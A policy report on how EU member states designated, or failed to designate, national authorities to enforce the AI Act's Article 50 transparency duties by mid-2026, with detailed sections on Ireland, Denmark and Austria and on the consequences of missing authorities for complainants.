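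The defenders are right about the basic duties. Companies could, without 30 pages of guidance, add "You are chatting with an AI" to their websites or tell viewers that a video of a chef was AI-generated. So a company that had done nothing by July 2026 can't blame the Guidelines.

The complaint is stronger where the drafts changed. A publisher that followed the first draft of the Code might have built a system for logging editorial reviews that the final version didn't require. Most of the late changes relaxed the rules, so companies that had followed the drafts generally did more work than they needed to. AI agents are the main exception, because late additions on how they should identify themselves could require product changes.

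When the duties began, businesses in several countries did not know which national authority could answer their questions or give them time to adapt.

### Which countries had an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities under the Act. Each also had to name a single point of contact to deal with the Commission and other countries' authorities (Bundesnetzagentur, *Single Point of Contact*). By March 2026, the Commission's list contained only eight of the 27 contacts, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

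The eight were Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* noted that the national decisions in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still awaiting final adoption. The list also left out countries such as Finland and Malta that had chosen their authorities.

The Future of Life Institute published a fuller count on 17 June 2026, about six weeks before Article 50 began to apply. It checked whether each country had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify some high-risk AI. Only the market surveillance authority matters for Article 50.

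| Status in June 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A proposal, an announcement or one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

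Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Italy was in the first group. Germany's bill had not passed either chamber of parliament. Poland's had passed the lower house on 11 June and was waiting for the upper house. Spain still had no notifying authority, but it had set up a specialised AI agency in 2023, so it was better prepared for Article 50 than the table suggests.

By 1 September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had identified 72 bodies with a role under the Act in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including 41 market surveillance authorities. About two-thirds of the countries spread the work across existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection. Some bodies were still missing from the Commission's lists, which Cabas Arráiz attributes to administrative delay.

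The 41 authorities were not necessarily ready to handle complaints. The total is also a poor guide to how many countries were covered, since Ireland alone had designated 15. Cabas Arráiz lists Austria as having a centralised system, based on an advice service that had no enforcement powers under the Act in June. The mapping is therefore a better guide to how countries plan to enforce the Act than to whether they can do so yet.

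#### Ireland

Ireland had designated its 15 market surveillance authorities in 2025, but they could not yet enforce the AI Act. The Act applies directly in Ireland, but Irish legislation has to give the authorities their powers to supervise and enforce it, according to Matheson's *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. A country can therefore meet the deadline for naming an authority a year before that authority can fine anyone.

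The Irish government published the AI Regulation Bill on 19 June 2026. Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Bill Digest*, list four existing laws it would amend, including those governing the central bank, the communications regulator and the consumer protection authority. The president signed it on 21 July, 12 days before Article 50 began to apply. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), the law set up the AI Office of Ireland, an independent body separate from the Commission's AI Office, and Paul Byrne is its first chief executive.

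The new office coordinates the system and acts as Ireland's single point of contact, but it is not itself a market surveillance authority, William Fry notes. Existing regulators investigate companies in their own fields. This lets a financial regulator use its knowledge of banks, but people may not know which of 15 bodies covers a hotel's chatbot. How useful the office is to complainants will depend partly on how well it directs them to the right regulator.

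Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. That matters less under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because the Commission's AI Office supervises most large chatbots.

#### Denmark

Denmark was less prepared in August than it had looked in June. The Future of Life Institute had put it in the top group because a law in force since August 2025 named the Agency for Digital Government as the coordinating authority. But on 6 August 2026, B.T. reported that the ministry responsible was still working on designating the authorities. The previous government's bill to set up the supervision had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

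Most likely, the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act that already applied, such as the banned practices, and the lapsed bill would have covered the rest. For Article 50, the ministry's account is the better evidence, because it is more recent and comes from the body that has to make the appointments.

Both consumers and businesses had reason to object. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry argued that companies can't postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year, so they should be able to expect an authority to advise them.

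#### Austria

Austria's opposition Green party (Grüne, 2026) complained three days before Article 50 began to apply that the government had not even published a draft law, and blamed a year of arguments over which body should be responsible. The party has an interest in making the government look bad, and it praised its own work in setting up an AI advice service at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator in 2024. But its main claim matches the June count, which also showed that Austria had appointed no authority.

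The advice service can explain the rules to a company, but it can't demand documents or impose a fine without a law giving it those powers. The Greens wanted the government to turn it into the enforcement authority, which would probably be quicker than setting up a new one.

### What a missing authority means for complaints

The duties in Article 50 apply even where nobody enforces them. If the bakery chain opens a shop in Vienna and advertises it with an unlabelled deepfake, it breaks the Act just as it would in Vilnius. A customer in Lithuania can complain to the communications regulator, but the Greens warned that people in Austria would have a right to complain and no body to receive the complaint.

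Someone in Vienna can still complain to the Commission's AI Office about ChatGPT, but the AI Office can't take over the case about the bakery chain just because Austria has no authority. Consumer organisations, courts and data protection authorities can deal with deception or misuse of personal data, but not with a missing label by itself.

A new authority could later pursue a breach that continues, such as a chatbot that still has no notice that it is an AI. Short advertising campaigns are harder to pursue because the advertiser may have deleted the video by the time an authority starts work, and the only evidence may be a copy that a customer saved. National law will partly determine whether the authority can fine a company for a breach that ended before the authority was appointed.

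The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country that has not designated an authority, and the Court of Justice can ultimately rule against that country. Such a case puts pressure on the government, but it usually takes years and does not resolve the customer's complaint.
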